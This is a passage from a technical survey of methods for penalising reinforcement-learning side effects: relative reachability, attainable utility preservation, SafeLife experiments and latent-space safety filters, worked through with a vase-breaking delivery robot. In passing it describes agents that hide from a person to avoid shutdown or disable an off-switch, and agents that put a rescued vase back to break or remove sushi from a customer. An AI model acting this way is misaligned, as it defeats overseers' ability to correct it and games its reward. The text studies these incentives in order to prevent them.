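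Forgetting studies are poorly suited to detecting this failure because they measure losses in performance on tasks other than the trained one. The agent pursues its reward and causes its side effects on the trained task, where these studies measure only success. They therefore miss a change from careful to careless behaviour if the reward doesn't depend on it.

How long careful behaviour lasts depends on the reward and on any KL penalty. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the best policy has a simple form, which Chen and colleagues use in their analysis:

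$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{\,r(y)/\beta}$$

A hypothetical robot already delivers every parcel successfully by one of two routes, Short or Long. Before training, it takes Long 80% of the time when a glass vase stands on Short and 30% of the time when a rubber cone of the same size stands there, so its choice uses information about glass. Training then rewards speed, so that a delivery earns 1 by Short and 0.9 by Long. The table shows how often the best policy takes Long.

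| KL penalty | Glass vase | Rubber cone |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% | 30% |
| $\beta = 0.5$ | 77% | 26% |
| $\beta = 0.05$ | 35% | 5% |
| None | 0% | 0% |

With the weaker penalty of 0.05, the value Chen and colleagues used, the robot breaks far more vases than before but still treats glass differently from rubber. Without a penalty, even this small difference in reward eventually leads the robot to treat them the same. None of this requires the robot to forget anything. In all four cases, it could answer every question about glass correctly and get the same benchmark score.

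Measuring both what knowledge a model retains and whether the same model uses it would therefore take two tests, each run before and after reward training. In one, researchers would ask the model about breakage outside the task. In the other, they would swap the vase for the cone during a delivery, without mentioning breakage, and record whether the model chose a different route. Shenfeld, Chen, Zhang, Luo, Hu and their colleagues did not run this comparison. Their results show how well models retain skills and knowledge after reward training, but not whether the models use that knowledge when the reward doesn't require it.

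If the swap made no difference after training, the robot might have stopped predicting the breakage during deliveries, or it might still predict it and take Short anyway. Probing the network's activations at the moment of choice could help distinguish these cases. Telling the robot that breakages now reduce its reward would be less informative. An immediate switch to Long would confirm that the network still encoded the fact that vases break, but not that it was predicting breakage before the instruction mentioned it.

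## Intervention experiments: penalising side effects through learned representations

A designer can protect a vase by subtracting reward when the agent breaks it, but would also have to anticipate everything else the agent might damage, such as lamps and wet paint. An impact penalty doesn't require such a list, but the agent has to measure its impact in some representation of the state. If that representation is the same for an intact vase and a broken one, breaking the vase adds nothing to the penalty.

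### Relative reachability

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, build a penalty from two choices. One is a baseline state $s'$, which stands for how things would have been without the agent's interference. The other is a measure $d$ of how far the actual state deviates from it. At each step the agent receives

$$r(s_t,a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

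where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. With a suitable $\beta$, the penalty outweighs the small gain from walking through a vase but not the large gain from breaking eggs when the task is to make an omelette.

Their measure starts from the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$:

$$R(x;y) = \max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma_r^{N_{\pi}(x;y)}\big]$$

Here $N_\pi$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$. With $\gamma_r = 1$, reachability is the highest achievable probability of ever arriving. Relative reachability is the average loss of reachability over all states:

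$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big)$$

In the delivery task, the robot can reach all four states while the vase is intact, but only two once it is broken. With $\gamma_r = 1$ and Wait as the baseline, Short therefore has a deviation of 0.5 and Long has a deviation of 0. Always taking Short has a value of $10 - 0.5\beta$, so the robot avoids breaking the vase if $\beta$ is above about 10.5.

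A simpler measure, unreachability, depends only on whether the agent can return to the baseline state. It reaches its maximum of 1 after any irreversible action, so breaking a hundred vases at once is penalised no more than breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a small grid world where a box blocks the way to a goal. The agent could push the box into a corner, where it would stay, or take a slightly longer path that left the box movable. It could not exactly undo either push, so unreachability penalised both equally and the agent pushed the box into the corner. With relative reachability, it nearly always took the longer path.

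### The choice of baseline

The same experiments compared three baselines, each of which can create its own bad incentive.

| Baseline | State used for comparison | Possible problem |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The state when the agent began | The agent prevents changes that others cause |
| Inaction | The state if the agent had never acted | The agent undoes its own good work |
| Stepwise inaction | The state if the agent had skipped its latest action | The penalty misses delayed effects |

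In one test, a conveyor belt carried sushi to a hungry customer. With the starting state as the baseline, agents penalised for lost reachability took the sushi off the belt to stop the customer from eating it, which would have been irreversible. In another, the agent was rewarded for rescuing a vase from the end of a belt. With the inaction baseline, which is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, several versions of the penalty led it to rescue the vase, collect the reward and put the vase back to break.

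Stepwise inaction avoided both problems but can miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it breaks, the baseline also has the vase on the belt, so the agent isn't penalised. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare what would happen if the agent did nothing more from the actual state and from the baseline state. This requires a model that predicts the breakage, and their experiments used a perfect one. The penalty can also fail when inaction is itself harmful. If a driver on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes and any coffee in it spills, so the penalty would not count coffee spilled by the driver.

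### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, start from the assumption that designers will get the reward wrong and correct it later. The agent should then preserve its ability to pursue the corrected reward, whatever that turns out to be. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), uses $n$ auxiliary rewards, which the agent doesn't pursue but must remain able to pursue. In its later form, AUP subtracts this penalty from the task reward at each step:

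$$\lambda \times \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|Q_i^*(s,\text{Wait}) - Q_i^*(s,a)\big|$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty and $Q_i^*$ is the optimal action value under auxiliary reward number $i$. The comparison with Wait makes this a stepwise inaction baseline.

Take a single auxiliary reward of 1 for each step that begins with an intact vase. From the hall with an intact vase, Wait has an auxiliary value of $1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 10$, and so does Long. Short has a value of only 1, because the vase is broken from the next step onwards. Breaking the vase therefore incurs a penalty of $9\lambda$. Once it is broken, every action has an auxiliary value of 0 and there are no more penalties. Always taking Short is worth $10 - 9\lambda$ and always taking Long is still worth 4.74, so the robot spares the vase only if

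$$\lambda > \frac{10 - 4.74}{9} \approx 0.585$$

The penalty depends on whether the agent could reverse the damage. Suppose the robot could also mend a broken vase in one step. The auxiliary value of Short would rise to $1 + 0.9 \times 9 = 9.1$, and the penalty for breaking the vase would fall from $9\lambda$ to $0.9\lambda$. The penalty would fall even if the robot never mended anything, because the auxiliary values measure only what the robot could do.

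AUP penalises gains in auxiliary value as well as losses, because a penalty on losses alone would allow the agent to avoid shutdown. If waiting would let a person switch the agent off, hiding from that person raises the agent's auxiliary values compared with waiting. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) also uses a stepwise inaction baseline, but penalises only negative changes.

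Delay can weaken the penalty on avoiding shutdown too. In one test, the agent had two steps in which to disable an off-switch. Disabling it on the first step changed the auxiliary value very little, because an agent that waited could still disable it on the second. With a discount factor of 0.996 and an auxiliary reward for staying switched on, the penalty is 1, whereas comparing with actual shutdown would give 250. The version of AUP without a planning model failed this test.

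In the 2019 experiments, Turner and colleagues generated auxiliary rewards at random by giving every state a number between 0 and 1. The most surprising result was that five such rewards were enough to produce good behaviour in a grid world where the side effect was pushing a crate into a corner. They conclude that the optimal values of many different rewards rise and fall together, so an agent that protects a few of them tends to protect the rest. But each random reward was defined on complete states, including the position of the crate.

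### When the penalty uses merged states

An agent that learns from images has to define auxiliary rewards on something smaller than the images, and its own latent state is an obvious candidate. For a delivery robot trained on reward, that state could be the two-state representation, hall and detour, which combines states that differ only in the vase. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety problems in world models, distinguishes a state that suffices for the task from one that suffices for safety. Two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward yet differ in a variable needed to choose a safe action.

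When the states with an intact vase and a broken vase are merged, each action has the same penalty in both. In the original task, Short and Wait both start and end in the hall, so they have equal auxiliary values and the penalty for Short is 0, whether the short route breaks a vase or passes an empty corner.

The penalty can still depend on the robot's position. With an auxiliary reward of 1 for each step spent in the hall, the hall is worth 10 and the detour is worth $0.9 \times 10 = 9$. Taking Long, the route that leaves the vase intact, then incurs a penalty of $0.9 \times (10 - 9)\lambda = 0.9\lambda$ on every trip, while Short incurs none. Always taking Long is worth $4.74\,(1-\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 0.6$, which was enough to protect the vase when the auxiliary reward depended on it, Long is worth 1.89 and Short is still worth 10.

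A better choice of $\lambda$ can't fix this. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends AUP by replacing the auxiliary values with arbitrary scoring functions and adjusting $\lambda$ during use, with guarantees on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. Adjusting $\lambda$ changes how cautious an agent is about differences in the scores. If Short and Wait have equal scores, their difference is 0 at any $\lambda$. The agent could then meet a target rate of undesirable outcomes only by other means, such as becoming too cautious to act at all.

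### SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) tests penalties in a much larger environment based on Conway's Game of Life, where each cell in a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. The agent earns reward by creating patterns in marked places or by removing red cells. The levels also contain green patterns that do not affect the reward but are often fragile, so a careless agent can destroy them just by walking through. These patterns correspond to the vase, except that they can also get in the way of the task.

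Agents trained only on reward learned their tasks within two million steps. Their side effects fell by 30–50% early in training as the agents became less erratic, but did not fall further as the agents became more skilled. Wainwright and Eckersley also tried penalising every cell that differed from its starting value. In levels where new cells grew at random, this penalty gave agents a reason to destroy the new growth.

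They suggested that agents might estimate side effects better with a learned model of the environment, and cited MuZero. But a MuZero model trained only on SafeLife's reward would not have to predict green cells that don't affect the task.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, applied AUP to SafeLife without using a representation trained on reward. Training had three stages:

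1. The agent acted at random for 100,000 steps. A variational autoencoder then learned to rebuild each observation from a single number. This number became the auxiliary reward.
2. For the next million steps, a second network learned the value of each action under that auxiliary reward.
3. For the remaining 3.9 million steps, a new agent learned the task with the AUP penalty, while $\lambda$ rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

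Turner and colleagues mainly compared their method with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, trained on the task reward alone. They measured side effects as the Wasserstein distance between the final arrangement of green cells and the arrangement that would have developed without the agent. They also tested a variant that replaced the autoencoder with a random projection, a fixed random weighting of the pixels in a shrunken image. Percentages in the table are relative to PPO.

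| Task | AUP: side effects | AUP: reward | Random projection: side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creating patterns, few green cells | 27.8% | Higher than PPO | Level with DQN, another agent without a penalty |
| Removing red cells | About 75% | Similar to PPO | Similar to PPO |
| Creating patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower than PPO | Slightly worse than AUP |
| Creating patterns amid random growth | 39% | 111% | 52% |

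AUP reduced side effects on all four tasks, though by only a quarter when the agent had to remove cells. Agents penalised for every change from the starting state caused fewer side effects than AUP agents on the second and third tasks, but earned less reward. On the fourth, they usually earned none. Turner and colleagues attribute AUP's advantage to its small penalty for reversible changes, such as pushing a crate aside when the agent can push it back.

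They prove a bound that supports this explanation. If the agent can certainly get from $s$ to $s'$ in $k_1$ steps and back in $k_2$, then for any reward between 0 and 1, the optimal values of the two states differ by at most

$$\frac{1-\gamma^{\max(k_1,k_2)}}{1-\gamma}$$

The delivery robot can move between the hall and the detour in one step each way, so the values of those two positions differ by at most 1. The values of the intact-vase and broken-vase states can differ by as much as 10, because the robot can't undo the break.

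Turner and colleagues tested their SafeLife agents on the same levels used for training, usually eight at a time, and performance varied with the set of levels. In a separate series of runs on the first task, AUP with the same settings earned 98% of PPO's reward with just over half its side effects, a smaller reduction in side effects than in the main comparison. The agents stopped moving when $\lambda$ was well above 0.5.

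### Why one number was enough

A single number describes far less of a SafeLife level than the two-state representation does of the delivery hall. AUP could still work because the number served only as the auxiliary reward. The network that estimated auxiliary action values received the game state as input, so its estimates could depend on any cell that affected the number's future values.

In the delivery task, suppose shards make the detour impassable and the auxiliary reward is 1 for each step spent in the detour. This reward depends only on the robot's position, but a network that receives the whole image can learn that the hall is worth 4.74 with an intact vase and 0 with a broken one. Breaking the vase then incurs a penalty of $0.9 \times 4.74\lambda \approx 4.26\lambda$. If shards don't affect the robot's movements, the penalty for breakage is 0 again, even with the whole image.

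SafeLife resembles the version with blocked detours. A disturbed pattern can spread and change many other cells, so many auxiliary rewards will depend on it. Turner and colleagues similarly suggest that destroying patterns lowers the optimal value of many rewards. The green patterns also cover enough cells to affect an average over the whole picture, which may be why even a random weighting of pixels worked on the fourth task.

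Turner and colleagues tried latent states with 1, 4, 16 and 64 dimensions, using random weights to combine multiple dimensions into an auxiliary reward. For most training set sizes, agents with larger latent states caused more side effects. Their learning curves suggest that rewards built from more dimensions were harder to learn, so the estimated auxiliary values were probably less accurate. The exception was training with a new level in every episode, where 16 dimensions could reduce side effects considerably without reducing reward, perhaps because one number can't describe so many levels.

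Using several auxiliary rewards didn't help either, although it had in the small grid worlds, and Turner and colleagues had no firm explanation. They suspected that the penalty worked partly by guiding the agent towards good ways of doing its task, because AUP agents sometimes learned faster than PPO agents. Some of the reduction in side effects may therefore have come from better learning rather than from preserving the agent's options.

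A household scene is less favourable. Reconstruction favours large, changing features, so an autoencoder that compresses the scene to one number would probably record a flickering screen rather than a small vase. The screen changes the same way whether the robot takes Short or Wait, so an accurate auxiliary value would be equal for both and the penalty would be 0. Random exploration would make this worse, because the robot would soon break its only vase.

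### Learning caution from a separate agent

Miret, Majumdar and Wainwright (2020), in *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)*, train two agents on SafeLife. A "virtual safe agent" learns only to avoid side effects, using a signal that SafeLife provides at each step. The task agent minimises

$$L_{\text{task}} + \beta\, D(\pi_{\text{task}}, \pi_{\text{safe}})$$

where $D$ measures how far its action probabilities are from those of the safe agent. Miret and colleagues tried both a form of the Wasserstein distance and the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$.

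This loss can push the task agent's encoder to record whether the vase is broken, even though the task reward doesn't depend on it. Suppose the safe agent chooses equally between Long and Wait while the vase is intact, and equally among all three actions once it is broken. A robot that always takes Short has a Jensen–Shannon distance of 0.69 from the safe agent in the first case and about 0.32 in the second. To imitate the safe agent in both cases, the robot has to tell them apart.

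Miret and colleagues compared SARL with an agent whose reward was directly reduced by SafeLife's side-effect signal. The two approaches gave broadly similar results on three of four tasks. On the fourth, which involved removing cells in a changing environment, the directly penalised agent caused very few side effects because it did little and failed to complete the task. The SARL agents learned the task.

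The more distinctive result was that a safe agent trained to create patterns in a static environment could guide a new agent that removed cells in a changing one. Transfer in the reverse direction also worked. These pairs generally did about as well as agents trained together from the start, although they took longer to finish levels that involved creating patterns in a changing environment. Miret and colleagues selected the reported policies by their results on the 100 test levels, so the scores may be somewhat optimistic. The method also needs a measure of side effects before training begins, though the transfer experiments show that an agent can reuse such a measure across tasks.

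### Safety filters on latent states

Work since 2025 has moved from penalties during training to filters that check each action before a robot carries it out. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) introduced a filter that runs inside a pretrained world model. The safety controllers in the experiment with overheating wax were filters of this kind.

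People first label recorded observations as safe or failed, and a classifier $l(z)$ learns to give failed latent states a negative score. The filter then learns a safety value

$$V(z) = \min\big\{l(z),\ \max_a V(z')\big\}$$

where $z'$ is the latent state that the world model predicts after action $a$. This is the lowest score the robot will encounter if it acts as safely as possible from now on. If the value predicted after a proposed action falls to a chosen threshold or below, the robot takes the safest available action instead.

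In the delivery task, let $l$ be 1 for an intact vase and $-1$ for a broken one. With an accurate model, the predicted value is 1 after Long and $-1$ after Short, so a filter with a threshold of 0 blocks Short. But if the encoder records the vase and the dynamics wrongly predict that it stays intact, the predicted value after Short is also 1, and the filter lets the robot break the vase.

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, address such errors by treating unfamiliar latent states as unsafe. Their filter, UNISafe, detects unfamiliar states by measuring how much several predictive models disagree. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, show that all the models can agree on a wrong prediction. In their simulation, a car entered a slippery zone that raised its speed by half. The disagreement stayed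 low, and the car hit an obstacle.

Cao and Bansal's own filter uses prediction errors the robot can observe directly. At each step, it measures the distance between the latent state the model predicted and the one inferred from the new observation. It then uses the lowest safety value among all latent states within a radius based on recent errors. Suppose the predicted state has a safety value of 0.6, and the value falls by 1 for each unit of distance towards failure. If recent errors are about 0.2, the filter uses a value of 0.4, and if they are about 0.5, it uses 0.1. If it intervenes when the value is below 0.15, it would do so only in the second case.

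In one of their tests, a simulated arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. The world model and the classifier learned from 3,000 recordings, of which 1,286 were failures. In one example, the original filter intervened only after the vase had tilted too far to recover, while the adaptive filter pulled the arm back in time. Over many trials with ordinary model errors, the adaptive filter had the fewest failures and a success rate similar to the others. When Cao and Bansal deliberately mismatched the model's timing or delayed its observations, UNISafe had fewer failures still but often left the task unfinished.

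They also tested a real robot arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. When the observations were out of date, their filter rescued twice as many failing throws as the best competing filter.

An observed error can reveal changes only in features that the encoder records. If the encoder merges intact and broken vases, the predicted and inferred latent states match after a breakage, so the error is 0. *AnySafe* (2025) depends on the encoder in the same way. The user specifies a hazard during operation by supplying an image, and the filter avoids latent states similar to the image's latent state. An encoder that ignores vases would map an image of shards in the hall to the same latent state as an image of the hall without them.

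### How much caution a merged state requires

A filter on merged states can still prevent every breakage if it also refuses many harmless actions. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) derive a lower bound on these refusals in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*. They sort recorded transitions into cells of similar latent states and similar actions, and define the overlap as the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains an unsafe one. Suppose a filter treats all transitions in a cell alike and lets no unsafe one through. Mootz and colleagues prove that the proportion of safe transitions it blocks can't be lower than the overlap.

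For example, suppose a record contains 100 safe transitions and 10 breakages. In 40 of the safe transitions, the robot took Short when the vase stood elsewhere, and in the other 60 it took Long or Wait. If the latent state records only the robot's position, the 40 safe Short transitions share a cell with the 10 breakages. The overlap is then 40%, and a filter that prevents all the breakages has to forbid Short altogether. If the latent state also records the vase's position, the overlap can fall to 0.

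In practice, designers tolerate a small rate of missed hazards, $\delta$, and can set the filter's threshold to meet it using unsafe examples held out of training. With 99 such examples and $\delta = 0.05$, the threshold is the fifth-lowest danger score among them, and the filter refuses any action scoring at or above it. The chance of accepting a new hazard is then at most 5%, if new hazards resemble the held-out ones. This guarantee holds for any encoder, including one that ignores the vase, but a poor encoder makes the filter refuse more safe actions.

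Mootz and colleagues used this to compare three designs on a task where a ball had to pass a block, seen in images of 64 by 64 pixels:

- A classifier trained on the latent state of an unchanged world model.
- A world model trained with the safety labels as an additional target.
- A separate encoder, trained only on the safety labels, beside an unchanged world model.

At the same $\delta$, the separate encoder had the lowest overlap, refused the fewest safe actions and let the planner reach the most goals. It receives the original image, so it can recover details that the world model's encoder discards, but not properties the camera doesn't capture, such as the temperature of wax.

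### Comparing the remedies

No study described here compares a separate safety encoder, a reconstruction loss and human labels on the same side effects, but the separate results suggest where each would fail.

| Remedy | Evidence | Side effects it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct images | A one-number autoencoder helped AUP cut side effects in SafeLife by about 25–72% | Changes to small objects, or to objects that rarely change |
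| Add safety labels to the world model's training | More overlap than a separate encoder in the navigation task | Hazards that nobody labelled |
| Train a separate encoder on safety labels | Least overlap and fewest refusals in the navigation task | Hazards that nobody labelled |

Reconstruction is the only one of these that doesn't require people to name the harm. It also keeps the auxiliary reward independent of the task reward, which is probably why AUP could protect cells that SafeLife's reward ignored. The SafeLife experiments therefore don't test whether a penalty computed from a latent state trained on reward works. An experimenter could test this by replacing the autoencoder with the encoder of a PPO or MuZero agent and leaving the rest unchanged.

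Training on labels teaches a network the relevant feature directly, even if that feature covers only a few pixels, but it requires examples of the harm. Cao and Bansal's real arm learned from 150 failed throws, which is acceptable when the task involves only tomatoes. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) tries to use human effort more efficiently by adapting its questions about side effects as it learns, and reports good results in four simulated domains.

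A separate encoder trained on labels about vases can ignore lamps for the same reason that the delivery robot's encoder could ignore vases. Krakovna and colleagues doubt that overseeing an agent in particular cases will reliably teach it a general rule against side effects. They expect the outcome to depend on how varied the cases are and how well the agent generalises from them, both of which are hard to measure. They propose combining a general penalty with human feedback, for example by letting people decide which states matter most in the reachability average. Such weights would protect the vase only if the representation had a separate state for the hall with the vase intact.
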